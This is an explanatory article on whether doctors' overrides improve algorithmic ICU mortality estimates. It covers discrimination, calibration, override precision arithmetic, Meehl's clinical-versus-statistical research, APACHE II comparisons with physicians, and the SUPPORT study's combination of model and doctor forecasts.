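# When human reviewers should override algorithmic risk estimates: evidence from intensive care

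## What an override is and how its effect on accuracy is measured

An override is a reviewer's decision to replace or set aside an algorithm's estimate or recommendation in a particular case. Hospitals, courts and employers now rely on human reviewers to catch errors in AI predictions, so it matters whether overrides make forecasts better or worse. Some of the longest-running evidence comes from intensive care units (ICUs), which treat patients whose organs have failed or may soon fail. Many of these patients die. Since the 1980s, hospitals have had severity scores, which are fixed formulas that turn a patient's measurements, age and illnesses into points and usually into a probability of death. Doctors also forecast the risk of death at the bedside, and their forecasts often differ from the scores'.

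In an invented example, a score gives a 71-year-old man with pneumonia a 20% chance of dying in hospital, and the doctor who has just examined him puts it at 60%. She may have private information, meaning facts the algorithm did not receive, such as his wife's report that he has not left his bed for three months. Or she may be looking at the same blood results that went into the score and giving them more weight than she would have last week. Only a long run of such disagreements can show whether the doctor or the score forecasts better. One patient's outcome is not enough, because one in five patients with a true risk of 20% die.

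Intensive care is about as good a setting as medicine offers for comparing the accuracy of forecasts. A large unit admits hundreds of patients a year, and the outcome is hard to dispute and usually known within weeks. Students, nurses, trainees and senior doctors can all give a forecast for the same patient on the same day. A parole board, by comparison, never learns what the prisoners it kept inside would have done if released. The ICU does have a flaw as a setting, because a forecast of death can change the treatment and therefore the outcome.

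### Discrimination, calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster can rank patients well and still get the level of risk wrong. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank patients who die above those who survive. Suppose a forecaster gave risks of death of 70% and 40% to two patients who died, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three who survived. Matching each death with each survivor makes six pairs, and the patient who died had the higher forecast in all of them except the 40% against the 50%. The share of pairs ranked correctly, 5/6 or about 0.83, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

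The AUC depends only on the order of the risk estimates. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but decisions based on those estimates would then direct even women at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery.

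Such a division destroys calibration, which means that events given a probability of, say, 30% happen about 30% of the time. If 100 patients receive a forecast of 30% and 60 of them die, the forecasts were far too low for that group, even if the ranking was good. Scores very often have this problem when they are moved between hospitals. *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* (2026) checked a mortality score against ICU registries, which are shared databases of admissions. Ranking was tolerable, with a pooled AUC above 0.70 in every subgroup of patients except those on invasive ventilation, where it was 0.68. But the ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.28 in one registry to 6.18 in another. In the first registry, the score forecast more than three deaths for each one that occurred, and in the second, about six times as many patients died as it had forecast.

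A doctor working where the ratio was 6.18 could improve on the score by raising every number it produced, with no insight into any particular patient. A statistician could do the same by refitting the score to local data. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrate the tumour model this way and note that doing so cannot improve discrimination, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A doctor's advantage over a badly calibrated score may therefore be one that recalibration would have removed, so better ranking is the more interesting contribution for a reviewer to make.

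The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. For the five patients above, the gaps are 0.3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mean of their squares is 0.15. A forecaster who knew only that two in five would die, and gave everyone 40%, would get 0.24. If all the original forecasts are halved, the AUC remains 0.83 but the Brier score worsens to 0.23, almost as bad as giving everyone 40%. The score also depends on the death rate. Giving every patient the average risk earns 0.25 in a unit where half the patients die and 0.09 in a unit where one in ten does. Brier scores from different hospitals are therefore a poor basis for comparison, but a doctor and a risk score can be compared fairly on the same patients.

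For the man with pneumonia, replacing the score's 20% with the doctor's 60% cuts the squared error from 0.64 to 0.16 if he dies and raises it from 0.04 to 0.36 if he lives. Over many patients like him, the replacement lowers the average squared error whenever more than 40% die, which is the midpoint between the two estimates. The doctor's estimate can therefore improve accuracy without being exactly right, as long as it is closer than the score's to the actual death rate.

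### The arithmetic of overriding

Many decisions force the probability into a yes or a no. With the line at 50%, the score forecasts that the man will survive and the doctor forecasts that he will die, and exactly one of them is right. That makes the bookkeeping simple. Let r be the share of all cases in which the reviewer overrides, and let π be the override precision, the share of overrides in which the reviewer was right and the algorithm wrong. Each good override turns an error into a correct forecast, and each bad one does the reverse. The gains are rπ, the losses are r(1 − π), and

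change in accuracy = rπ − r(1 − π) = r(2π − 1).

Suppose a model forecasts correctly for 850 of 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 85%, and the reviewer overrides 100 of its forecasts. If her overrides have a precision of 60%, she corrects 60 errors and makes 40 correct forecasts wrong, so accuracy rises to 87%. Accuracy stays at 85% if her precision is 50% and falls to 83% if it is 40%.

A precision of 50% is hard to reach because the model errs in only 15% of cases. If a reviewer picked 100 of 1,000 patients at random and reversed their forecasts, she would be right 15 times and wrong 85 times, and accuracy would fall from 85% to 78%. To improve accuracy, she has to choose patients for whom the model errs more than half the time, which is over three times its usual rate. Just to keep accuracy from falling, she must be at least 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong forecast as a right one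 (85 divided by 15). For a model that is 95% accurate, the figure is 19. A more accurate model therefore requires the reviewer to be better at spotting its errors, while giving her fewer errors to learn from.

The formula does not require the doctor to be the better forecaster overall. A doctor who would get only 75% of forecasts right working alone can still improve on a model that gets 85% right, provided she overrides it only where her judgment is strongest. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, the final forecasts are the same as her own and their accuracy is 75%.

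Plain accuracy is a crude measure, though. In a unit where one patient in ten dies, predicting that every patient will survive is 90% accurate but useless. Accuracy also treats every error as equally bad.

### When the two errors have different costs

Van Calster and colleagues show that choosing a decision threshold involves weighing benefits against harms. Clinicians often use a 10% risk of malignancy as the threshold for advanced ovarian surgery. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer properly treated, and so valuing the benefit of treating one cancer at nine times the harm of one unnecessary operation.

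The same reasoning changes the break-even precision for overrides. If an alarm is a forecast of death, and a missed death is c times as harmful as a false alarm, then adding an alarm that the model did not raise prevents c units of harm when the reviewer is right and causes 1 unit when the reviewer is wrong. The harm prevented equals the harm caused when πc = 1 − π, so the break-even precision is 1/(1 + c). Cancelling an alarm prevents 1 unit of harm when the reviewer is right and causes c units when the reviewer is wrong, so the break-even precision is c/(1 + c).

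| Cost of a missed death, in false alarms | Decision line this implies | Precision needed to add an alarm | Precision needed to cancel one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 95% |

If one missed death counts as much as nine false alarms, the earlier conclusions can reverse. If the 100 overrides at 40% precision are all added alarms, accuracy drops to 83%, but the reviewer catches 40 deaths, which count as much as 360 false alarms, while adding 60 false alarms. If the 100 overrides at 60% precision are all cancelled alarms, accuracy rises to 87%, but the reviewer removes 60 false alarms while creating 40 missed deaths, which count as much as 360 false alarms. A study that reports one precision figure for all overrides, without separating added from cancelled alarms, can hide either result.

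The 10% figure in the table justifies adding alarms only if the reviewer knows something about the patients she picks. If the model is well calibrated and its alarm threshold is already 10%, fewer than 10% of the patients below that threshold die, so adding alarms among them at random does net harm. Where a forecast of death may lead a team to withdraw treatment, a false alarm is the more serious error, and the last two columns of the table change places.

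### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists were debating whether experts or formulas make better forecasts long before hospitals had severity scores. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared forecasts made by an expert thinking over the facts about a person (clinical) with forecasts made by a formula combining them (statistical). Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on matters such as parole, college grades and recovery from schizophrenia. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula had done as well or better in every one. In a 1943 study, college counsellors forecast new students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory,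 an eight-page questionnaire and an interview. An equation using only two of these facts, an aptitude score and the school record, matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men.

Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared formulas with clinicians. They counted one as more accurate only when the gap was sizeable, roughly 60% correct against 50%. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician in 8, and the other 64 were roughly level. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, which gave them an advantage. The reviewers had hoped to find areas in which clinicians might excel, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more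 accurate on average. They had a substantial lead in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and so had no substantial lead in more than half.

Meehl himself supplied the best-known case for overriding. An equation gives a certain professor a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the researcher learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is immobile in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep the 0.84, because the broken leg settles the matter and is too rare for anyone to have built it into the equation. Such facts are worth considering even though each is rare, because there may be a great many different ones, which together cover a fair number of people.

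Grove and Meehl deny that experts can spot broken legs reliably. They use the override arithmetic in reverse, working from overall accuracy to how often experts are right when they disagree with the formula. Where expert and formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the disagreements. If experts were right in most of those, they would beat the formula overall. The studies show that they do not, so experts tend to be wrong when they go against the formula. For example, suppose a doctor is 82% accurate, a model is 85% accurate, and they disagree on 130 of 1,000 patients. The doctor must have been right in 50 of the disagreements and wrong in 80, which is an override precision of 38%.

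The inference is sound for the disagreements as a whole, but they may be of two kinds, as Grove and Meehl themselves say. In some cases the expert has noticed a real broken leg. In others, perhaps most, the expert has only weighed the formula's own facts less well or less consistently. Suppose that 30 of the doctor's 130 disagreements rested on a decisive fact and that she was right in 24 of them, while in the remaining 100 she was right only 26 times. If she overrides at every disagreement, the bad overrides outweigh the good ones and accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. If she overrides only in the 30, it rises to 86.8%. For such a case, Grove and Meehl advise experts to go against the formula now and then but to "set a high threshold" for doing so. They knew of no study that had tested the idea.

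The threshold should depend on how easily the new fact can be verified and how strongly it predicts the outcome. The broken leg is convincing because anyone can see a hip cast, and wearing one all but rules out a trip to the cinema. The wife's report that the man with pneumonia had spent three months in bed is weaker on both counts, since she may be exaggerating and three months in bed makes death more likely but not certain. Her report is still a better reason to override than a second opinion on the blood results, because it adds a fact that the score lacks.

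People find exceptions easily and may find too many. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a test that Robyn Dawes ran on unsuspecting colleagues at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department was about to screen out applicants with low grades and test scores. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed the screen, but he also included any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength. The committee didn't notice and rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. For each applicant below the cutoff with a special strength, another above it had a comparable one. A strength that seems to justify an exception when one reads a single file looks ordinary when compared with the other applicants' files.

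The same chapter reports that in the few experiments where people saw a formula's answer and could try to improve on it, they did worse than the formula. In one, subjects picked the winners of a baseball award after being told, truthfully, that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always picking that candidate would have given 14 correct answers. Subjects who knew baseball well and those who didn't both averaged fewer, and the knowledgeable subjects did worse, apparently because they used this rule less. These are small studies of judgments far from medicine, and Dawes and colleagues say that the number of contexts is small.

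In medicine, Dawes and colleagues found exceptions to the general pattern. In a 1989 study, an ICU doctor had forecast outcomes better than APACHE II, a version of a common severity score called the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. Dawes and colleagues answered that the comparison was unfair because the doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, and that a formula given the same observations might have done better. They added in a footnote that the newer APACHE III had since proved superior to such judgment. Their objection is fair if the question is which method combines facts best. It matters much less for overrides, because a doctor at the bedside does have the extra facts, and they are a reason to listen to her until somebody adds them to the formula.

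ICU studies differ on whether physicians or models predict better. McClish and Powell (1989), in *How Well Can Physicians Estimate Mortality in a Medical Intensive Care Unit?*, compared forecasts for 523 patients and found an AUC of 0.89 for the physicians against 0.83 for a model built on APACHE II. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* (2025) reports AUCs for 827 patients in a more recent study, with 0.68 for the physicians and 0.83 for APACHE IV, though again the physicians and the model had different information. The article cites the finding from other fields that people make too many exceptions to algorithms, and it leaves open whether ICU doctors do the same. Comparing AUCs cannot answer that question, because each AUC summarises how a forecaster ranks all the patients, while the precision of overrides depends on the smaller number about whom doctor and score disagree.

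## Doctors against severity scores in the first day of intensive care

Many of the early comparisons used APACHE II, a severity score that William Knaus and colleagues introduced in *APACHE II* (1985). It rates a patient from 0 to 71 points based on 12 routine measurements, age and previous health. In 5,815 admissions to the ICUs of 13 hospitals, a higher score was closely associated with a higher risk of dying in hospital.

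### How APACHE II arrives at a probability

A measurement in the normal range scores zero, and the score rises the further the measurement is above or below that range. Staff use the worst value from the first 24 hours. The ranges below come from Merck Manuals' *Acute Physiologic Assessment and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II Scoring System*. The patient is the 71-year-old man with pneumonia from the invented example, with some invented measurements added.

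| Item | Worst value in 24 hours | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 38.7 °C | 1 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 65 mm Hg | 2 |
| Heart rate | 118 a minute | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 30 a minute | 1 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 58 mm Hg | 3 |
| White blood cells (thousands) | 17 | 1 |
| The other six measurements | normal | 0 |
| Age | 71 | 5 |
| Severe chronic illness | none | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** |

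A logistic equation then turns the points into a probability. It works with the odds of death, meaning the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and MSD Manuals' *APACHE II Scoring System by Diagnosis* gives it as

ln(odds) = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + 0.603 (after emergency surgery only) + diagnosis weight.

*Computing the predicted death rate for acutely ill patients with APACHE II*, from Medical Algorithms, lists the weights. The weight for a lung infection is 0, so the man's total is −3.517 + 0.146 × 15 = −1.327. His odds of death are e^−1.327, or 0.265, and his probability is 0.265/1.265, or 21%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.16, so five roughly double them. The diagnosis can matter more than the measurements. If he had the same 15 points after a drug overdose, which has a weight of −3.353, his risk would be under 1%.

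For the equation to match his doctor's estimate of 60%, he would need 27 points, 12 more than he has. His three months in bed add none, because chronic health points go only to patients with a weakened immune system or a severe organ disease such as cirrhosis or advanced heart failure. Severe chronic lung disease would have added 5 points and raised his estimated risk to about 36%.

### Twelve studies and the diagnostic odds ratio

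*Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues, 2006) reviews 12 observational studies that compared doctors' predictions of death with those of a score or other rule. Summary curves from seven of the studies gave an AUC of 0.85 for the doctors and 0.63 for the scores. The doctors also predicted better across all 12 studies, with a ratio of diagnostic odds ratios of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

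The diagnostic odds ratio measures how strongly a yes-or-no forecast is associated with the outcome. It is the odds of a death forecast among patients who died, divided by the same odds among those who survived. A ratio of 1 means the forecast is no better than chance. Suppose 100 patients die and 100 survive, and a forecaster is correct for 60 in each group. The odds of a death forecast are 60 to 40 among those who died and 40 to 60 among those who survived, so the ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.667, or 2.25. If the forecaster is correct for 78 in each group, the ratio is about 12.6.

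These figures are close to those in the review by Sinuff and colleagues, which reported a diagnostic odds ratio of 12.43 for doctors and 2.25 for scores across the seven studies. The doctors' advantage was about as large as the difference between being right 78% of the time and being right 60% of the time.

The measure is useful for pooling because studies draw the line between "will die" and "will live" in different places. A cautious forecaster misses more deaths and raises fewer false alarms than a bold one, yet both can have the same odds ratio. If the ratio (OR) stays the same wherever the line falls, it also fixes the AUC. Fill (2007), in a master's thesis on pooling such studies, gives the formula:

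AUC = OR × [(OR − 1) − ln OR] / (OR − 1)².

Putting in 12.43 gives 0.85, and putting in 2.25 gives 0.63, the two AUCs in the review.

Dividing 12.43 by 2.25 gives a ratio of 5.5 in the doctors' favour for the seven studies, nearly three times the 1.92 for all 12. The other five must have shown a much smaller lead, or none, and must have counted heavily in the average. The most likely reason for the difference is how the studies reported their results. A summary curve needs counts of right and wrong yes-or-no forecasts, which a study that rated patients by probability may not give. Walter and Sinuff, who had co-written the review, later described a way to include such studies. Their method converts an AUC into the matching odds ratio so that both kinds of study can enter one average (*Studies reporting ROC curves of diagnostic and prediction data can be incorporated*, 2007). If the five extra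 studies came in this way, the doctors' lead was much larger where researchers had cut the score into yes and no than where they had kept its full range.

Chance may have contributed too, because odds ratios from small samples are unstable. When Fill simulated forecasts with a true odds ratio of 20 and 50 patients in each group, repeated samples with the same cutoff gave ratios from 11.7 to 32.7.

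The figure for all 12 studies is the better guide to the size of the doctors' lead because it leaves none of them out. If doctors have an AUC of 0.85, that figure, a ratio of 1.92, puts the scores' AUC at 0.78 rather than 0.63, so doctors lead by 0.07 rather than 0.22.

### Where the studies disagree

McClish and Powell found that doctors had a lead of about this size. The AUC was 0.89 for doctors and 0.83 for an APACHE II model. These correspond to odds ratios of roughly 21 and 10, so the doctors' odds ratio was about twice the model's. However, the model was better calibrated in the middle of the probability range.

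Two other studies of medical ICUs from those years had different results. Brannen, Godfrey and Goetter (1989), in *Prediction of Outcome From Critical Illness*, found that critical care doctors predicted outcomes significantly better than APACHE II. They thought the score might still support a doctor's judgment, especially for patients with a predicted risk of death below 30%. Kruse, Thill-Baharozian and Carlson (1988) made a similar comparison and found no significant difference. The largest study in which staff did better than the score took place in a mixed medical and surgical unit. Marks, Simons and colleagues (1991), in *Predicting outcome in intensive therapy units*, had a doctor and a nurse forecast the outcome for 568 patients on admission. Of these patients, 260 died, and the staff predicted outcomes better than APACHE II.

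*Forecasting Survival in the Medical Intensive Care Unit*, a study from the 1990s, collected estimates from doctors and nurses several times during each patient's stay. The doctors tended to be better calibrated, while APACHE II ranked patients slightly better. This was the reverse of McClish and Powell's result, though overall the doctors and APACHE II did not differ significantly. The staff consistently underestimated survival.

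Chang, Lee and Jacobs (1989), in *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients*, found the same kind of error in daily forecasts. Two doctors and the unit's nurses each predicted death for some patients who lived, whereas a computer program that followed the daily trend in patients' scores did not. A program can avoid this error by predicting very few deaths, so the result does not show that it was the better forecaster overall. Avoiding the error still matters where a prediction of death might lead to treatment being withdrawn.

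Doctors have done less well in more recent studies. *Predicting hospital mortality* (Patrício, Marques and colleagues, 2012) tested the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II), a European counterpart of APACHE, and reported an AUC of 0.84 for the score and 0.77 for consultants. The study had only 72 patients and 18 deaths, so the intervals around the two figures overlap widely, and it could not have settled which predicted better. In a much larger Dutch cohort, a score also did better than doctors.

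### Why the doctors were ahead

The most natural explanation is that doctors have information the score lacks, and there is direct evidence that APACHE II left out where patients came from, which any doctor on the unit knows. Escarce and Kelley (1990), in *Admission Source to the Medical Intensive Care Unit Predicts Hospital Death*, looked at where 235 patients had been before they reached intensive care. For those who came straight from the emergency department, APACHE II was about right, predicting that 25% would die when 22% did. It predicted too few deaths among patients who arrived by some other routes. A plausible reason is that a patient who gets worse after days of treatment on a ward is at greater risk than an untreated patient with the same blood results.

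The next version, APACHE III, appeared in 1991 and included the patient's location before intensive care in its equation. Dawes and colleagues said this version had overtaken clinical judgment. Other things also changed between the versions, so the improvement cannot be credited to that addition alone. But it is consistent with the idea that doctors had predicted better than the earlier version partly because they had information the formula lacked.

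Severity scores already include much of what a doctor notices at the bedside. *Predicting Mortality*, a summary of the Simple Intensive Care Studies, describes a test of 19 physical examination findings in 1,075 patients. Five were independently linked to death within 90 days: breathing rate, blood pressure, body temperature, altered consciousness and reduced urine output. APACHE II already scores the first four, though it measures some of them differently. A fast breathing rate at the bedside is therefore no reason to raise the score's estimate.

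Turning the score into a yes-or-no forecast of death explains another part of the doctors' lead. Ho, Dobb and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of admission and worst 24-hour Acute Physiology and Chronic Health*, tested APACHE II on 11,107 admissions to an Australian ICU and found an AUC of 0.846. With a cutoff of 50% risk, the score classified 85.4% of patients correctly, but forecasting survival for everyone would have been right for 83.7%, since only 16.3% died. Almost all of the score's skill was in separating patients with a 5% risk from those with a 30% risk, and a 50% cutoff forecasts survival for both.

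Reducing a score to yes or no can lower its AUC substantially. Suppose a score predicts death for 35 of every 100 patients who die and 7 of every 100 who survive. The AUC of these yes-or-no predictions is 0.64, the average of the 35% of deaths it predicted and the 93% of survivors it classified correctly. Fill's formula estimates the AUC of the full score at 0.79. A summary curve is meant to recover that higher figure, but it can do so only if the odds ratio is about the same at every cutoff. A doctor who answers yes or no loses detail in the same way, but she chooses her own cutoff, whereas the researcher chooses the score's. Since doctors also did better than the score in McClish and Powell's study, which compared probabilities, the use of a cutoff could explain some of the doctors' lead in the seven studies, but not all of it.

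A common objection to severity scores is that they describe groups and provide no information about an individual. Skrobik and Kavanagh (2006), in *Scoring systems for the critically ill*, illustrate this with body weight. If 90% of 1,000 patients weigh less than 100 kg, we can't tell from the percentage which ones do. Marks and colleagues likewise thought that neither APACHE II nor the staff's forecasts were suitable for decisions about individuals.

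The body-weight example leaves out the facts about each patient that make a score useful. If the database also included everyone's height and waist size, one could make a fair guess at who weighed over 100 kg. A score must distinguish between individual patients to rank them well enough for an AUC of 0.85. The objection to scores also applies to a doctor's estimate of 60%, since she bases it on what happened to patients she considers similar.

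Ho and colleagues computed APACHE II twice for every patient, once from the worst values of the first 24 hours and once from the values on admission. The two versions ranked patients about equally well, but the average predicted risk was 19.3% with the worst values and 15.5% with the admission values. A patient's predicted risk can therefore change by several percentage points depending on which values are used. This is a good reason not to treat a prediction such as 21% as exact, but it is no reason to expect a doctor's estimate to be more accurate.

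Doctors may also have predicted mortality well partly because they decide on treatment. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality* (2004) found that staff withdrew life support more often when doctors had estimated the chance of survival at below 10%, so some predictions of death may have helped cause it.

### How well scores usually rank patients

An AUC of 0.63 is well below what severity scores normally achieve. *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993), which introduced the score, reported an AUC of 0.86 in patients whose data had not been used to build it. Developers usually report the best figures a score will ever get, but independent results are not much lower. *The reaper rarely phones ahead*, a PulmCCM newsletter article, summarises a review of mortality tools tested in papers from 2009. In that review, APACHE averaged 0.79 across 19 studies. That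 average may be slightly too high, since less prominent journals tended to report higher accuracy.

Newer versions have not performed much better. The developers of APACHE IV reported an AUC of 0.88, but in *Which model is superior in predicting ICU survival* (2022) it scored only 0.785, slightly below APACHE II at 0.803. Scores do worse among patients who all have the same serious illness, because their risks differ less. In *Multiple organ scoring systems for predicting in-hospital mortality of sepsis patients* (2025), three scores had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76.

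The AUC of 0.63 is therefore not a fair figure for scores in general, and it was also imprecise. The confidence interval around the scores' odds ratio of 2.25 ran from 0.78, which is worse than chance, to 6.52, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.78. Only the very top of that range comes near the usual results, and the estimate from all 12 studies also falls there. Despite the doctors' lead, Sinuff and colleagues judged both kinds of forecast only moderately accurate and of limited use for decisions in the first 24 hours.

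The best machine-learning models, which find patterns in patient records instead of adding up fixed points, have reached higher AUCs than the best severity scores. Barboi, Tzavelis and Muhammad (2022), in *Comparison of Severity of Illness Scores and Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed 20 studies that tested 47 such models against severity scores on the same data. AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 for the models and from 0.58 to 0.86 for the scores. The models can use many more facts than the scores, including trends over time, and some drew on years of medical history.

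The models' lead over severity scores is less certain than it appears. Only 7 of the 20 studies tested a model on patients from elsewhere, only 9 reported calibration, and Barboi and colleagues rated just 4 as having a low risk of bias. Half of the studies used records from the same Boston hospital. A model fitted to one hospital's practices may lose much of its advantage at another, as severity scores do. These studies also don't compare the models with doctors, which requires a separate set of studies.

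### What a better score does to overrides

How often a doctor is right when she disagrees with a score depends on the quality of the score. Suppose the doctor has an AUC of 0.85, as in the review, and the score has an AUC of 0.63. Both give yes-or-no forecasts of death, with each cutoff set so that the forecasts are right equally often for patients who die and patients who survive. By the formulas above, the doctor is right for 78% of patients and the score for 60%. If their errors are independent, then in 100 patients only the doctor is right for 31 (78% of the 40 the score gets wrong), and only the score is right for 13 (22% of the 60 it gets right). Overriding the score at every disagreement would have a precision of 31/44, or 70%.

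| AUC of the score or model | Right forecasts, score or model | Right forecasts, doctor | Override precision at every disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| 0.78 | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| 0.85 | 78% | 78% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 78% | 42% |

In practice, the doctor's errors and the score's are not independent, because both use many of the same blood results and will often be wrong about the same patients. They then disagree about fewer patients, and the same difference in accuracy moves the precision further from 50%, upwards in the first two rows of the table and downwards in the last. The doctor is equally skilled in every row. She could trust herself whenever she disagreed with the scores in the seven pooled studies, and she would still gain a little by doing so with a score of ordinary quality. The same habit would make the forecasts worse if the model had an AUC of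 0.90.

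## SUPPORT: combining a model's estimate with a doctor's

When a doctor and a model are equally accurate, overriding the model at every disagreement doesn't improve accuracy, but a formula that uses both estimates can still be more accurate than either. This method, called statistical combination, merges independent human and algorithmic estimates by a fixed formula, and no one adjusts the result by hand. A large American project, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT), tested it in the 1990s. SUPPORT also ran a trial that gave doctors survival estimates for their own patients, and the result was very different.

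### The model and the doctors

SUPPORT enrolled 9,105 adults at five teaching hospitals. All had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, such as metastatic lung cancer or sepsis with organ failure, and 47% died within six months. Many, but not all, spent time in intensive care. The forecasts were for survival at 180 days, a longer period than a severity score covers.

In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) built a survival model on 4,301 patients from the first phase of the project and tested it on 4,028 from the second. The model used each patient's diagnosis, age, neurological function, cancer status and days in hospital before joining the study, along with 11 physiological measurements from the patient's third day in the study. On the same day, interviewers asked the patients' doctors to estimate survival too.

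The model had an AUC of 0.79 in the patients used to build it and 0.78 in the new ones. The small drop suggests that the researchers had not fitted it too closely to the first group, although the new patients came from the same five hospitals. The doctors ranked patients as well as the model did, but the model was slightly better calibrated. When Knaus and colleagues combined the doctors' estimates with the model's, the AUC rose to 0.82. The combined estimates were also better at identifying patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die.

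Among the patients with cancer, any gain from combining the two estimates had to come from disagreements about individuals, because the doctors had little general bias to correct. Zhong and Lynn, in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, looked at 1,757 SUPPORT patients with advanced cancer, for whom 484 doctors had given estimates. The doctors' average estimate, the model's average estimate and actual survival were almost identical at both two and six months, so raising or lowering all the doctors' estimates would have achieved little. For individual patients, the doctors and the model often differed, and the doctors were as likely to be more pessimistic than the model as more optimistic.

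### How a formula merges two estimates

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of death and the doctor says 60%. The usual method first turns each probability into odds, which are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for the model and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 for the doctor. It then takes the natural logarithm of each, giving log-odds of −0.85 and 0.41. With equal weights of one half, the combined log-odds are

0.5 × (−0.85) + 0.5 × 0.41 = −0.22.

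The last step reverses the first two. The combined odds are e^−0.22, or 0.80, and the combined probability is 0.80/1.80, or about 44%.

A plain average would have given 45%, so the logarithms make little difference here. They matter more for extreme forecasts. If one forecast is 1% and the other is 50%, the plain average is 25.5%, while the average of the log-odds gives 9%. The lower figure is more sensible because a forecast of 1% requires strong evidence. Lowering a risk from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, while lowering it from 50% to 41%, also a drop of nine percentage points, divides them by only 1.4.

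Nobody has to guess the weights. A statistician can estimate them by logistic regression from past patients for whom both forecasts and the outcome are known:

ln(odds) = a + m × (model's log-odds) + d × (doctor's log-odds).

A computer finds the values of a, m and d that make the deaths and survivals in the records most probable. The constant a corrects any general tendency to forecast too many deaths or too few. The weight d measures how much the doctor's estimate adds to the model's. Suppose d is 0.5 and the model gives two patients the same risk. If the doctor gives one of them twice the odds of the other, that patient's combined odds are about 1.41 times as high (the square root of 2). If d is zero, the doctor's estimate adds nothing, but she may still be a good forecaster, since a doctor who always agreed with a good model would be accurate and add nothing to it.

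The weights on the doctor's and the model's estimates need not add up to one. Suppose half the patients in a ward die, and the doctor and the model both put one patient's risk of death at 20%. If they used entirely separate evidence, each set of evidence cuts the odds of death to a quarter of what they were. Together they cut the odds from 1 to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a risk of about 6%, which corresponds to a weight of one on each estimate. If both used the same blood results, the second estimate adds no information, so the risk stays at 20% and the weights add up to one. Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. When the weights add up to more than one, agreement between the doctor and the model produces a more extreme estimate than either gave. This may be why the combined SUPPORT estimates were better at identifying patients with very high or very low chances of survival.

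A model's estimate can be combined with a person's judgment even if the person gives no probability. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) describes a method for classifying images in which the person supplies only a label and the model supplies its confidence in each possible answer. The method weights the label according to how often people confuse one class with another. The combination made fewer errors on average than the person or the model alone, and it could improve on the person even when the model was less accurate.

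### Why the errors have to differ

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If two forecasters have random errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one forecaster. Averaging therefore halves the variance if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and doesn't change it if they always make the same error (ρ = 1).

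The same method can estimate the effect on the AUC. Suppose the doctor and the model each have an AUC of 0.78, as in SUPPORT, and their log-odds follow bell curves with the same spread among patients who die as among those who survive. The table shows the AUC of an equal-weight average for different correlations between their estimates among patients with the same outcome.

| Correlation between the two forecasters' errors | AUC of the combination |
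|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 |

The AUC of 0.82 in SUPPORT corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.4, which is plausible for a doctor and a model that both use the diagnosis, the patient's age and the blood results. Zhong and Lynn found a similar overlap in whole groups of patients. For each of the three cancer diagnoses they examined, the doctors' and the model's average estimates were wrong in the same direction.

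A model that is less accurate than a doctor can still improve her forecasts. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove this for a simple mathematical model of two noisy forecasts. A second forecast reduces the expected squared error whenever it contains useful information that the first lacks, provided the person combining them knows how both relate to the outcome. Knaus and colleagues could learn these relationships from thousands of patients with known outcomes.

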